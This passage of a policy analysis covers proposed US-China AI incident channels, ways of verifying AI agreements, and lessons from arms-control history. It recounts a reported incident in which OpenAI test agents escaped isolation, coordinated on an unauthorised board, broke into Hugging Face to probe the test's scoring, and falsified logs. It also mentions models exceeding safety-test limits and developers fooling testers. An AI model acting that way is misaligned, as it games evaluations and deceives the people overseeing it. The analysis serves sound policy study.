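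Even an accurate account would leave the important terms undefined. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions and let them act before an adversary does. He fears that without defined limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a recommendation in two seconds may be involved in the decision without having made it. The United States is also expanding its military use of AI and drones, and in September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command for that purpose (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

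Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump's other remarks clarify little. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but at the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The announcement is best read as a statement of intent, and a surprising one, since Trump had called guardrails impractical in May.

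According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, and the two teams had already worked on the agenda and the list of participants, online and in person. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place or led to anything. The leaders' conversation on 19 November would have met the White House's deadline of "by November", but it could hardly have settled how an incident channel works. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

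### What an incident channel needs

In September, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House had also given no starting date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but that as of 17 November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

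A secure line is the easy part. For a warning to travel from a company in one country to a victim in the other, six other things have to be in place:

1. Domestic reporting. Developers have to tell their own government about serious incidents, and quickly.

2. A threshold. The two governments need to agree on what is serious enough to report. If they wait for proof of serious physical or economic harm, as one proposal would, a warning may come too late to prevent it. If every unauthorised access by an agent counts, the staff may receive more reports than they can check. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, in an interview with VOA, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. That is a sensible division for a later review, but a poor trigger for an alert, because nobody may know at first which kind of incident it is.

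3. Staff. Paul Triolo, the consultant who stressed domestic reporting, thinks the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They would need to be on duty at all hours. They would also need a quick way to reach political leaders, which Sisson considers essential if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

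4. Authentication. The recipient has to know that a message comes from the other government and not from a criminal, or from an AI agent that has got into the system. Codes and regular test messages can establish this. They cannot establish that the message is true.

5. Protection of secrets. Triolo expects the durability of the channel to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance on a minimum: which systems are affected, when the incident began, whether it is continuing and what the recipient should block. None of this requires a description of the model.

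6. A duty to respond. The recipient should acknowledge a message within a fixed time, and a government that receives a question should have to look for the answer. If one of its developers is responsible, it should also make sure that the developer stops the activity.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes making the channel part of a standing body that would also write shared definitions, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. The body's working groups would include people from industry as well as technical and cybersecurity officials. Including industry is useful because the developer usually holds the records that explain what happened.

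### The Hugging Face attack with a Chinese target

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, during a test of how well the agents could carry out cyber operations. An independent investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was apparently to find out how the test's scoring system worked. The agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

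OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

Suppose the agents had broken into a similar platform in China, the dates were the same, and the planned incident channel already existed as the two governments have described it.

**11 to 13 July.** The attack begins on a Saturday. As with the Medicare breach, the channel fails at its first step because OpenAI has not yet noticed the attack and so cannot report it.

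**On 16 July,** the Chinese platform reports the attack to its government, so Beijing now knows more than Washington. Bessent has described a channel for warnings about a country's own models, but the United States has nothing to warn about yet. Beijing needs a way to ask whether the attack came from an American AI system, and it is unknown whether the channel would accept that question. The case would clearly qualify if the two governments had chosen unauthorised access as the threshold, but if they had chosen serious harm, an American official could reply that a break-in at a model-sharing website falls outside the agreement.

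Beijing also has to know which American office to ask. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither government has named an office to take such questions. The Treasury might have to pass the question to CAISI or the NSA, and then find someone to contact each main developer.

**17 to 19 July.** No federal rule requires the developers to search their records and answer by a deadline. Until one of them finds the agents, Washington can truthfully say only "we do not know". A government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same. Hundreds of coordinated intruders that falsify logs could easily look to Beijing like the work of an intelligence service. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has warned that, amid deep mistrust, one side could mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for deliberate escalation.

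On 20 July, OpenAI identifies its agents and moves to contain them. It might tell Washington voluntarily, but perhaps not quickly, since it reported the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. The published parts of the September agreement set no deadline for Washington to pass the news to Beijing.

After 20 July, Washington tells Beijing that the attack was an accident during a test. Authentication would show that Washington sent the message, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it. The best evidence is the agents' messages and the design of the test, but these would also show Chinese experts how OpenAI evaluates hacking ability and how its agents work together. Washington could safely share less, such as which flaw the agents exploited and which accounts they used. That would help the Chinese platform repair its systems, but it would not prove that nobody had ordered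 the attack.

The channel would therefore fail at several points, mostly for reasons inside the United States, but it could still be worth having. If Beijing had sent a direct question and a few technical details on 16 July, the US government might have persuaded OpenAI to check its test runs sooner. Even if the US reply were unhelpful, the channel would give Chinese leaders someone to talk to before they decided how to respond.

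The channel would probably work no better for the same attack in the other direction, because China's registration rules do not cover internal models either. It would be weakest if a criminal ran the agents on a downloaded open-weight model, because no developer would hold the records. Each government could still tell the other that it was under attack.

### Hotlines that worked and calls that nobody answered

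Commentators have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June and opened it on 30 August 1963. Written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before replying. Operators staffed the line around the clock and tested it every hour.

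The link proved its value in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, a US Navy ship, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to the ship and why. An AI channel would similarly let a government explain an event that its rival might otherwise take for hostile action. But Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing, whereas no American official could have explained what the agents were doing in the first week of the Hugging Face attack.

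The 1963 agreement created the hotline but did not oblige either side to report accidents over it. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. Including the word "unexplained" in an agreement on AI would let a government send a first notice before it knew whether an agent had malfunctioned, a criminal had misused a model or a foreign state had attacked. It would also make clear that sending a notice is not an admission of fault.

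The record of military contact between the United States and China is worse. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador could not reach Chinese officials by telephone for hours. The two defence ministries opened a secure line in 2008, but the problem persisted. On 4 February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

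In 2023 the equipment worked and the Chinese side knew who was calling, but it had no duty to answer. Beijing treated talks as something Washington had to earn, whereas Washington wanted them most when relations were worst. Rank may also cause trouble. Hegseth travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, but he seems to have had no separate meeting with Dong Jun, the Chinese defence minister. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests that this was because Washington has long avoided treating China's defence minister as the US defence secretary's counterpart.

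Godek and Elmgren cite a more encouraging example, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow in subject, and if both sides find them useful. This is good advice, but the maritime talks are an imperfect model because China cancelled them in August 2022, in the same protest that ended the climate talks, and they resumed only after the Woodside summit.

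An AI channel might avoid some of this trouble if it were civilian and mostly routine. Technical staff could exchange a test message every day and small incident reports every month, without waiting for a minister to approve each contact. They would then have some practice before a serious incident and would notice at once if the other side went silent. Beijing could still order its staff to stop replying during a crisis, but it would lose a channel that also protected Chinese networks.

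### Is this the most the relationship allows?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the limit of what the current relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still sees some value in dialogue because it could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

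Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was more hopeful after Lima, calling the statement on nuclear weapons an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk. The statement shows that the two countries can agree on a principle while they argue about chips, since Xi criticised American export controls at the same meeting. But it is weak evidence that they can run an incident channel, because it required neither government to change what it was doing. A channel would require each to admit embarrassing failures to its main rival, at short notice and perhaps before its own public had heard of them.

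Later events give both Sullivan and McGuire some support. The two governments held no official talks on AI for well over a year after Lima. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, the leaders have since extended the principle from nuclear weapons to other major military operations, which is the kind of progress Sullivan hoped for. But they put nothing in writing, and "joint guardrails" without any content fit McGuire's view better.

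McGuire's limit is most plausible for agreements that would slow a country's developers or reveal their methods, and a basic incident channel would do neither. Trump and Xi have already approved the channel, and much of what it lacks is administrative: an office on each side, a short form for reports, a schedule of tests and a deadline for replies. Reporting duties for American developers would be harder to establish, because they need action by the president and Congress, who have so far avoided it. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but she thought even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. Naming an office on each side and completing a test message would be a modest step of this kind. If the two governments cannot do this while the trade truce holds, even McGuire's estimate may be too optimistic.

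## Can promises between rivals be checked?

Even a well-staffed incident channel would be of limited use if each government suspected the other of withholding its worst news. Verification is the usual remedy, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it can also prevent an agreement. Inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles also see its radar and weak points, and their government could use that knowledge in a war.

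### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could secretly arm and one that watches it. The watching state needs a good enough chance of catching a violation to make cheating unattractive. The other state needs to know the checks won't reveal so much that its rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If no level of checking meets both conditions, the two states make no deal.

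A simplified example, with invented numbers in their formula, shows how this can happen. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 0.5 and, if it succeeds, leaves the cheater 10 better off than if the deal had collapsed. The deal is worth 4 to the cheater, who loses it if caught or when the new weapon comes to light. If the programme has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period, the watching state needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting it before it succeeds to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 46 per cent. If any checks better than 40 per cent would reveal enough to make an attack tempting, a deal could cover only the slower programme.

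Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The security office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but they did not agree to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed the inspections such an agreement would have required, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

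These cases show that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but it matters only when both sides want one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to an agreement in principle before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it. The American and Chinese announcements of 2026 contain no limit on training, so a lack of monitoring technology is not yet the main obstacle to such a limit.

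### Four promises about AI

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where civilian firms own the sites and the sites hold few other secrets. Companies own American data centres, but the chips an inspector would want to examine also hold the parameters of those companies' models, which a thief could copy and use at once.

How serious this is depends on the promise:

| Promise | What someone would have to observe | Main means | What could stay hidden | Secrets at risk |
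|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | What went wrong inside a company, and when its government found out | Victims' records; whistleblowers | Incidents with no foreign victim | Developers' logs and test methods |
| Test models before release | That the tests took place, on the version released | Repeating the tests | Models for internal use | Test questions; model parameters |
| Keep humans in control of major military action | How officers reach their decisions | Investigation after an accident | Approval that is only a formality | War plans and command systems |
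| Limit large training runs | Where the chips are and what they compute | Satellites, chip records, inspections, monitoring devices | Small or disguised sites; false records | Model parameters and training methods |

#### Incident reports

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese platform, the victim might discover the attack, and Beijing could then see whether Washington sent a warning. But victims don't always notice attacks. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. And if an agent escaped control inside its developer's own network, there would be no foreign victim.

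Over several years, each government could roughly measure the other's honesty by comparing its reports with the incidents that victims found for themselves. If Chinese companies discovered ten break-ins and Washington had already reported seven of them, Beijing could infer that it was hearing about most of the break-ins that victims can detect, but it would not know how many undetected ones Washington had left out. To prove that it had withheld nothing, Washington would have to let Chinese officials search the developers' logs, which also reveal test methods.

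A missing report does not prove that a government acted in bad faith, because a company may have hidden the information from it. Beijing could more easily check whether American law requires companies to report and whether anyone punishes those that don't. This evidence would be indirect, but collecting it would expose no secrets.

#### Tests before release

Outsiders can check this promise fairly well for open-weight models, because they can repeat the tests themselves. The developer could show that it had tested the same version by depositing a cryptographic hash in advance, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. The hash changes if anyone alters the file, but it does not reveal the parameters.

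Chinese institutes could test a closed American model through the developer's public service. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them false results, and that such tests would reveal nothing about models the company uses only internally.

A hardware feature called Confidential Computing might get round the first problem. The developer supplies its model and the testers supply their questions, both encrypted, and the chip runs only a program that both sides have approved. It then releases a signed result, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. A test between the United States and China would be harder, because Chinese officials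 would have to trust an American chip to run the program as agreed.

A reliable result would also be of little use if the test did not measure the danger. Baker and colleagues treat choosing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

#### Human control of military action

TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A software update could let a drone attack without an officer's approval, and no satellite would show the change. Even if an officer still pressed a button, an observer would need to know what the officer saw, how long the decision took and whether the officer could realistically have refused.

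The methods that researchers have developed for checking AI agreements offer little help. They are mostly meant to detect large amounts of computation, but Baker and colleagues point out that small systems may be enough for a narrow military task. Inspectors with access to command centres could learn more, but no army is likely to let them in, because they would also see how it plans to fight.

The two sides could at least discuss what the promise means. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could work through invented examples and say which decisions they would leave to a machine. The exercise would expose disagreements about the meaning of "major" without revealing a real war plan, though it would not verify that either side was keeping the promise.

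### Finding the chips

Large training runs are the easiest of the four subjects to observe because they require specialised chips, a lot of electricity and weeks or months of computing. An inspector must find the chips and then establish what they are used for.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders lose track of it. It measures size in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site of 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

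According to one analysis, data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. In one test, an automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If the owner tries to hide a site, even one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents could escape notice, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

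Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ceiling at 10²⁷. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, reaching a limit would take roughly this long:

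| Size of site, in H100 equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 10 months |

Satellites could help to police the highest limit, since anyone who wanted to break it within a year would need a very large site. They would help much less with the lowest limit, which a developer could break in a month with chips in an ordinary-looking building. Several small sites working together would be even harder to find. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same danger, and each reduction would make verification harder.

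Sales records can fill some of the gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and the sites Epoch has located hold only about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

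New chips are easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. If inspectors followed each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

This would be politically difficult between the United States and China. Beijing would have to open its growing domestic chip industry to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside such objections and the question of how the two governments would check each other's enforcement.

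### Reading what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to distinguish a banned training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues start from confidential declarations in which developers state what chips they own and what they used them for. They then describe six ways, or layers, of checking these declarations:

| Layer | How it would work | New hardware needed? | Readiness |
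|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of its work | Perhaps replacement chips | Limited versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | Yes; the strongest version requires redesigned parts | Unsolved technical problems |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and heat, which should match the declared work | Yes, and probably a separate secure computer | Unsolved technical problems |
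| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence | No | Ready to implement; effect uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No | Familiar from other agreements; effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | No | Already available; effect uncertain |

Baker and colleagues describe how ready verification methods are without giving an estimate in years. They think a determined state could probably defeat the technical layers until much more research is done. Their working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it has not been formally peer reviewed.

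They are cautious because security features in chips have had flaws before. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's secure computing products in 2024. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. The designer of a rival's chips could also have built in a hidden way to falsify the record.

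Taps and sensors avoid this because they don't require changes to the AI chips. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, and both governments could take the devices apart to look for spying equipment. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of a declared training run on computers they trust and check whether the results match. If the declared work accounts for much less electricity than the chips used, inspectors would have reason to ask what else was running. But small differences would fall within the margin of error, so this approach suits limits that can tolerate some undeclared work.

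Two proposals would need less information from inside the data centre. The draft treaty suggests restricting how fast chips can exchange data, because large-scale training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. This is simpler than monitoring every chip, and inspectors can compare the record with the developer's account, but the method does not help them find undeclared data centres.

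Insiders can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a large violation would probably also involve builders, suppliers and maintenance workers. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, closely watched team, which would become easier as AI took over more of the engineering. Whistleblowing between rivals is also dangerous. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to American inspectors could be prosecuted as a spy, and an American who reported a US project to Chinese inspectors could expect little sympathy at home. A joint programme would have to give whistleblowers legal protection before anyone relied on their reports.

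Publishing these methods could also help evaders, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. But a country is unlikely to trust a device whose design its rival keeps secret. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some checks and concealing others.

Checking an agreement signed in 2027 would therefore depend mostly on satellites, sales records, spies and staff. Together they might make a very large secret training run risky, but they could not reliably show whether a run inside a known data centre was banned or permitted.

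### Nuclear tests and missiles

Nuclear agreements have depended heavily on what a state can detect without its rival's help. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests, mainly because the Americans and Soviets could not agree on inspections to distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Both countries continued to test underground for decades.

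Instruments for detecting nuclear tests later improved. The international network built for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was small. But the treaty has never entered into force, so better monitoring was not enough by itself to produce a binding agreement.

Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on limiting long-range missiles failed in 1964 but succeeded in 1972 because satellites had by then made it possible to count fixed launchers without inspections. Under the 1972 agreements, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its weapons from them. A promise not to disguise large data centres could work the same way.

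Shorter-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections instead. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Confidential Computing aims to do the same for AI, answering one question without revealing anything else.

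Coe and Vaynman credit the redesigned inspections, but Soviet politics had also changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In a later book, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leadership can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Even a well-designed sensor might have achieved little under a leader who did not want a treaty.

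Catching a violation is also useful only if someone acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to confront cheating because it wants to protect the negotiations. The history of the 1987 treaty gives this view some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. With AI, a delay that long would make verification almost pointless, because a model trained in secret could be in use within weeks.

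States can also end monitoring that once worked. A year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Satellites kept working after the inspectors left, which is a good reason not to make an AI agreement depend entirely on devices the other side can switch off.

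### Biological weapons and smallpox

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and producing such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then broke it with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

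Biological weapons research is easier to hide than a missile silo. A laboratory that makes vaccines can use much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a small sample can grow into a large stock. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed system of inspections, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while putting the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories at risk. This is the most severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security.

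The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox without having to give up weapons or reveal how strong their armies were. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified effort from 1967. Health workers offered rewards for reports of new cases, and anyone could see whether the disease was disappearing. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

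The smallpox eradication campaign did not make the United States and the Soviet Union trustworthy in other respects. Former officials of the Soviet weapons programme say Moscow was preparing smallpox as a weapon while it helped to eradicate the disease. The cooperation still saved millions of lives, because the vaccine worked regardless of what else its donor was doing.

### What carries over to software

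AI chips resemble missile launchers in some ways. They are physical objects, a few companies make the best ones, and large groups of them need buildings and power. Agreements about chips can therefore borrow declarations, counting, factory inspections, and a ban on concealment from missile treaties.

Finished models are closer to biological weapons, because a copy takes little space and making one does not use up the original. If inspectors discovered a secret data centre after training had ended, its owner could already have moved the model elsewhere. Closing the site would then not eliminate the model in the way that dismantling a missile eliminates the missile.

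Civilian use further weakens the comparison with missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma states face when they want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian technology. Ballistic missiles have few civilian uses, but companies use the same AI chips to write software, discover drugs and develop offensive cyber tools, so inspectors who only count chips would learn little about how they are used.

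A neutral inspectorate could reduce some of the tension by reporting only whether a state had complied. But one side's spies could get into the organisation, as happened with the weapons inspectors in Iraq. A body that handled the parameters of leading models would be an even more attractive target for them.

Smallpox is a better comparison for shared dangers, such as flaws in software both countries use, than for limits on what either may build.

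### Promises that are useful without checks

An unchecked promise is safest when a state would have good reason to keep it even if its rival did not. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, because it did not think it needed them. Soviet cheating on the convention was dangerous, but the American decision had not depended on Soviet restraint.

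Incident reporting meets this test. Even one true warning leaves the receiving government better off, provided it does not take silence as proof of safety and neglect its own monitoring. The sender loses little if its report leaves out how the model works. A promise to test models before release is also worth making, because a dangerous model can harm its own country first. But each side should treat the other's closed models as untested unless it has its own evidence that they were tested.

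A promise to keep humans in control of major military action has some value too. Commanders have their own reasons to avoid machines that start wars by mistake, and the promise gives officers and legislators at home something to cite when a weapon appears to break it. But neither side should rely on the other to comply when planning its defences, especially if faster decisions would give an advantage in battle.

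A strict limit on training is the exception. The state that obeyed it would give up abilities that its rival might be building in secret. In the race games described earlier, a state benefits from restraint only when its rival is likely enough to hold back too or a disaster would be extremely damaging. Until the two governments can check such a limit, they would do better to test ways to check it. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, two years before their governments ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. American and Chinese engineers could try out sensors and network taps on a small group of older chips running a model that anyone can download.

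## How far can safety advance without a deal between the two?

The United States and China cannot yet verify compliance with a strict limit on AI training, and their 2026 announcements include no such limit. Safety could still advance if each country acts for its own reasons, if other states agree on standards, or if the companies that build the models slow down. People have proposed all three since July 2026. Under each proposal, some countries or companies could benefit without sharing the burden, Washington or Beijing might not take part, and promises might go unenforced, as earlier ones did.

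### Safety in parallel

Sheehan uses the term "AI safety in parallel" for an approach in which each country keeps developing AI but also reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Under this approach, a binding agreement would be welcome but not necessary.

American researchers would bring more years of research on frontier model safety to this work, and Chinese officials would bring more practice in regulating AI. Experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards for China's registration and testing system. Sheehan believes the system has not dramatically slowed innovation. He does not want the United States to copy it, because many of its rules conflict with free speech, but he thinks Americans could learn from how it runs.

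The United States and China would mainly exchange information. Sheehan thinks some of the most valuable information would be about how to test whether a model can discover a new pathogen or deliberately escape its operator's control. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and unofficial "track two" dialogues would cover the rest. If sharing a testing technique would reveal too much about how to build the ability being tested, the two sides could discuss their general approach instead.

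China has its own reasons to take part, even without American pressure. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a September essay from the German Marshall Fund, lists several models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests, including Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Sheehan thinks the approach can work despite distrust because neither side has to take the other's word for anything. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can ask how they test for it, and the answers will often show whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. He calls this confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions. Such exchanges could also ease the pressure to race a little, since leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume it has none.

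This method is better at detecting ignorance than bad faith. The Soviet scientists who worked on secret biological weapons presumably understood the dangers well. Washington could therefore learn from good answers by Chinese experts that China is able to test its models properly, but not whether it does.

Sheehan also rules out trading American chips for Chinese safety measures. If that is all Beijing wants, he would walk away, because officials who see safety as a concession to a foreign country will not keep working on it. His approach would keep the safety exchange separate from the bargaining over chips and minerals, but Washington would give up a possible way to press Beijing for more.

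### What Tsinghua and RAND add

Xiao's September proposal has much in common with Sheehan's. She suggests a joint technical group that meets regularly to compare experience as models develop. She also suggests that the relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller system for handling crises.

She goes further than Sheehan on cyber operations. The two governments could agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure need protection and write voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities they consider unacceptable. A list like this is close to a deal, because its value to one country depends on the other's restraint. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a power company might notice an attack without being able to tell who was behind it.

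Xiao also thinks progress depends on a minimum of mutual confidence, which would be easier to reach if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. Washington released a chip rule just before the Shenzhen summit, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI there. Talks can therefore continue without this restraint, though the leaders might have achieved more if tensions had been lower. Xiao criticises her own side too, noting that Beijing had yet to publish a clear agenda, which left Washington to shape much of it.

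*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, examines what such exchanges could give away. It points out that developers could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train the model to hack. Less obviously, interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired designs that make models more efficient but no safer. Such designs are especially useful to developers with little computing power, including Chinese ones under export controls. Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability, but RAND's examples show how hard it can be to identify these in advance.

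Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a later RAND proposal on preparing for cooperation that may come in the future. The RAND author argues that the United States benefits from keeping that option open and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. Washington can plan without Beijing's consent. For example, it could decide now which test methods it would share after a serious accident, though sharing them then would be too late to prevent that accident.

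Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote that one goal of the official talks should be safety agreements that constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints" on American AI. MacCarthy and Schonander cite his proposal but object that it would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would use it to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups to agree on principles, which each country then put into practice,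 according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

On 30 November Burnham gave a committee of MPs more detail about what he calls the Manchester Compact. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes four principles:

- People stay in control of AI systems and are able to notice problems and intervene.
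- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

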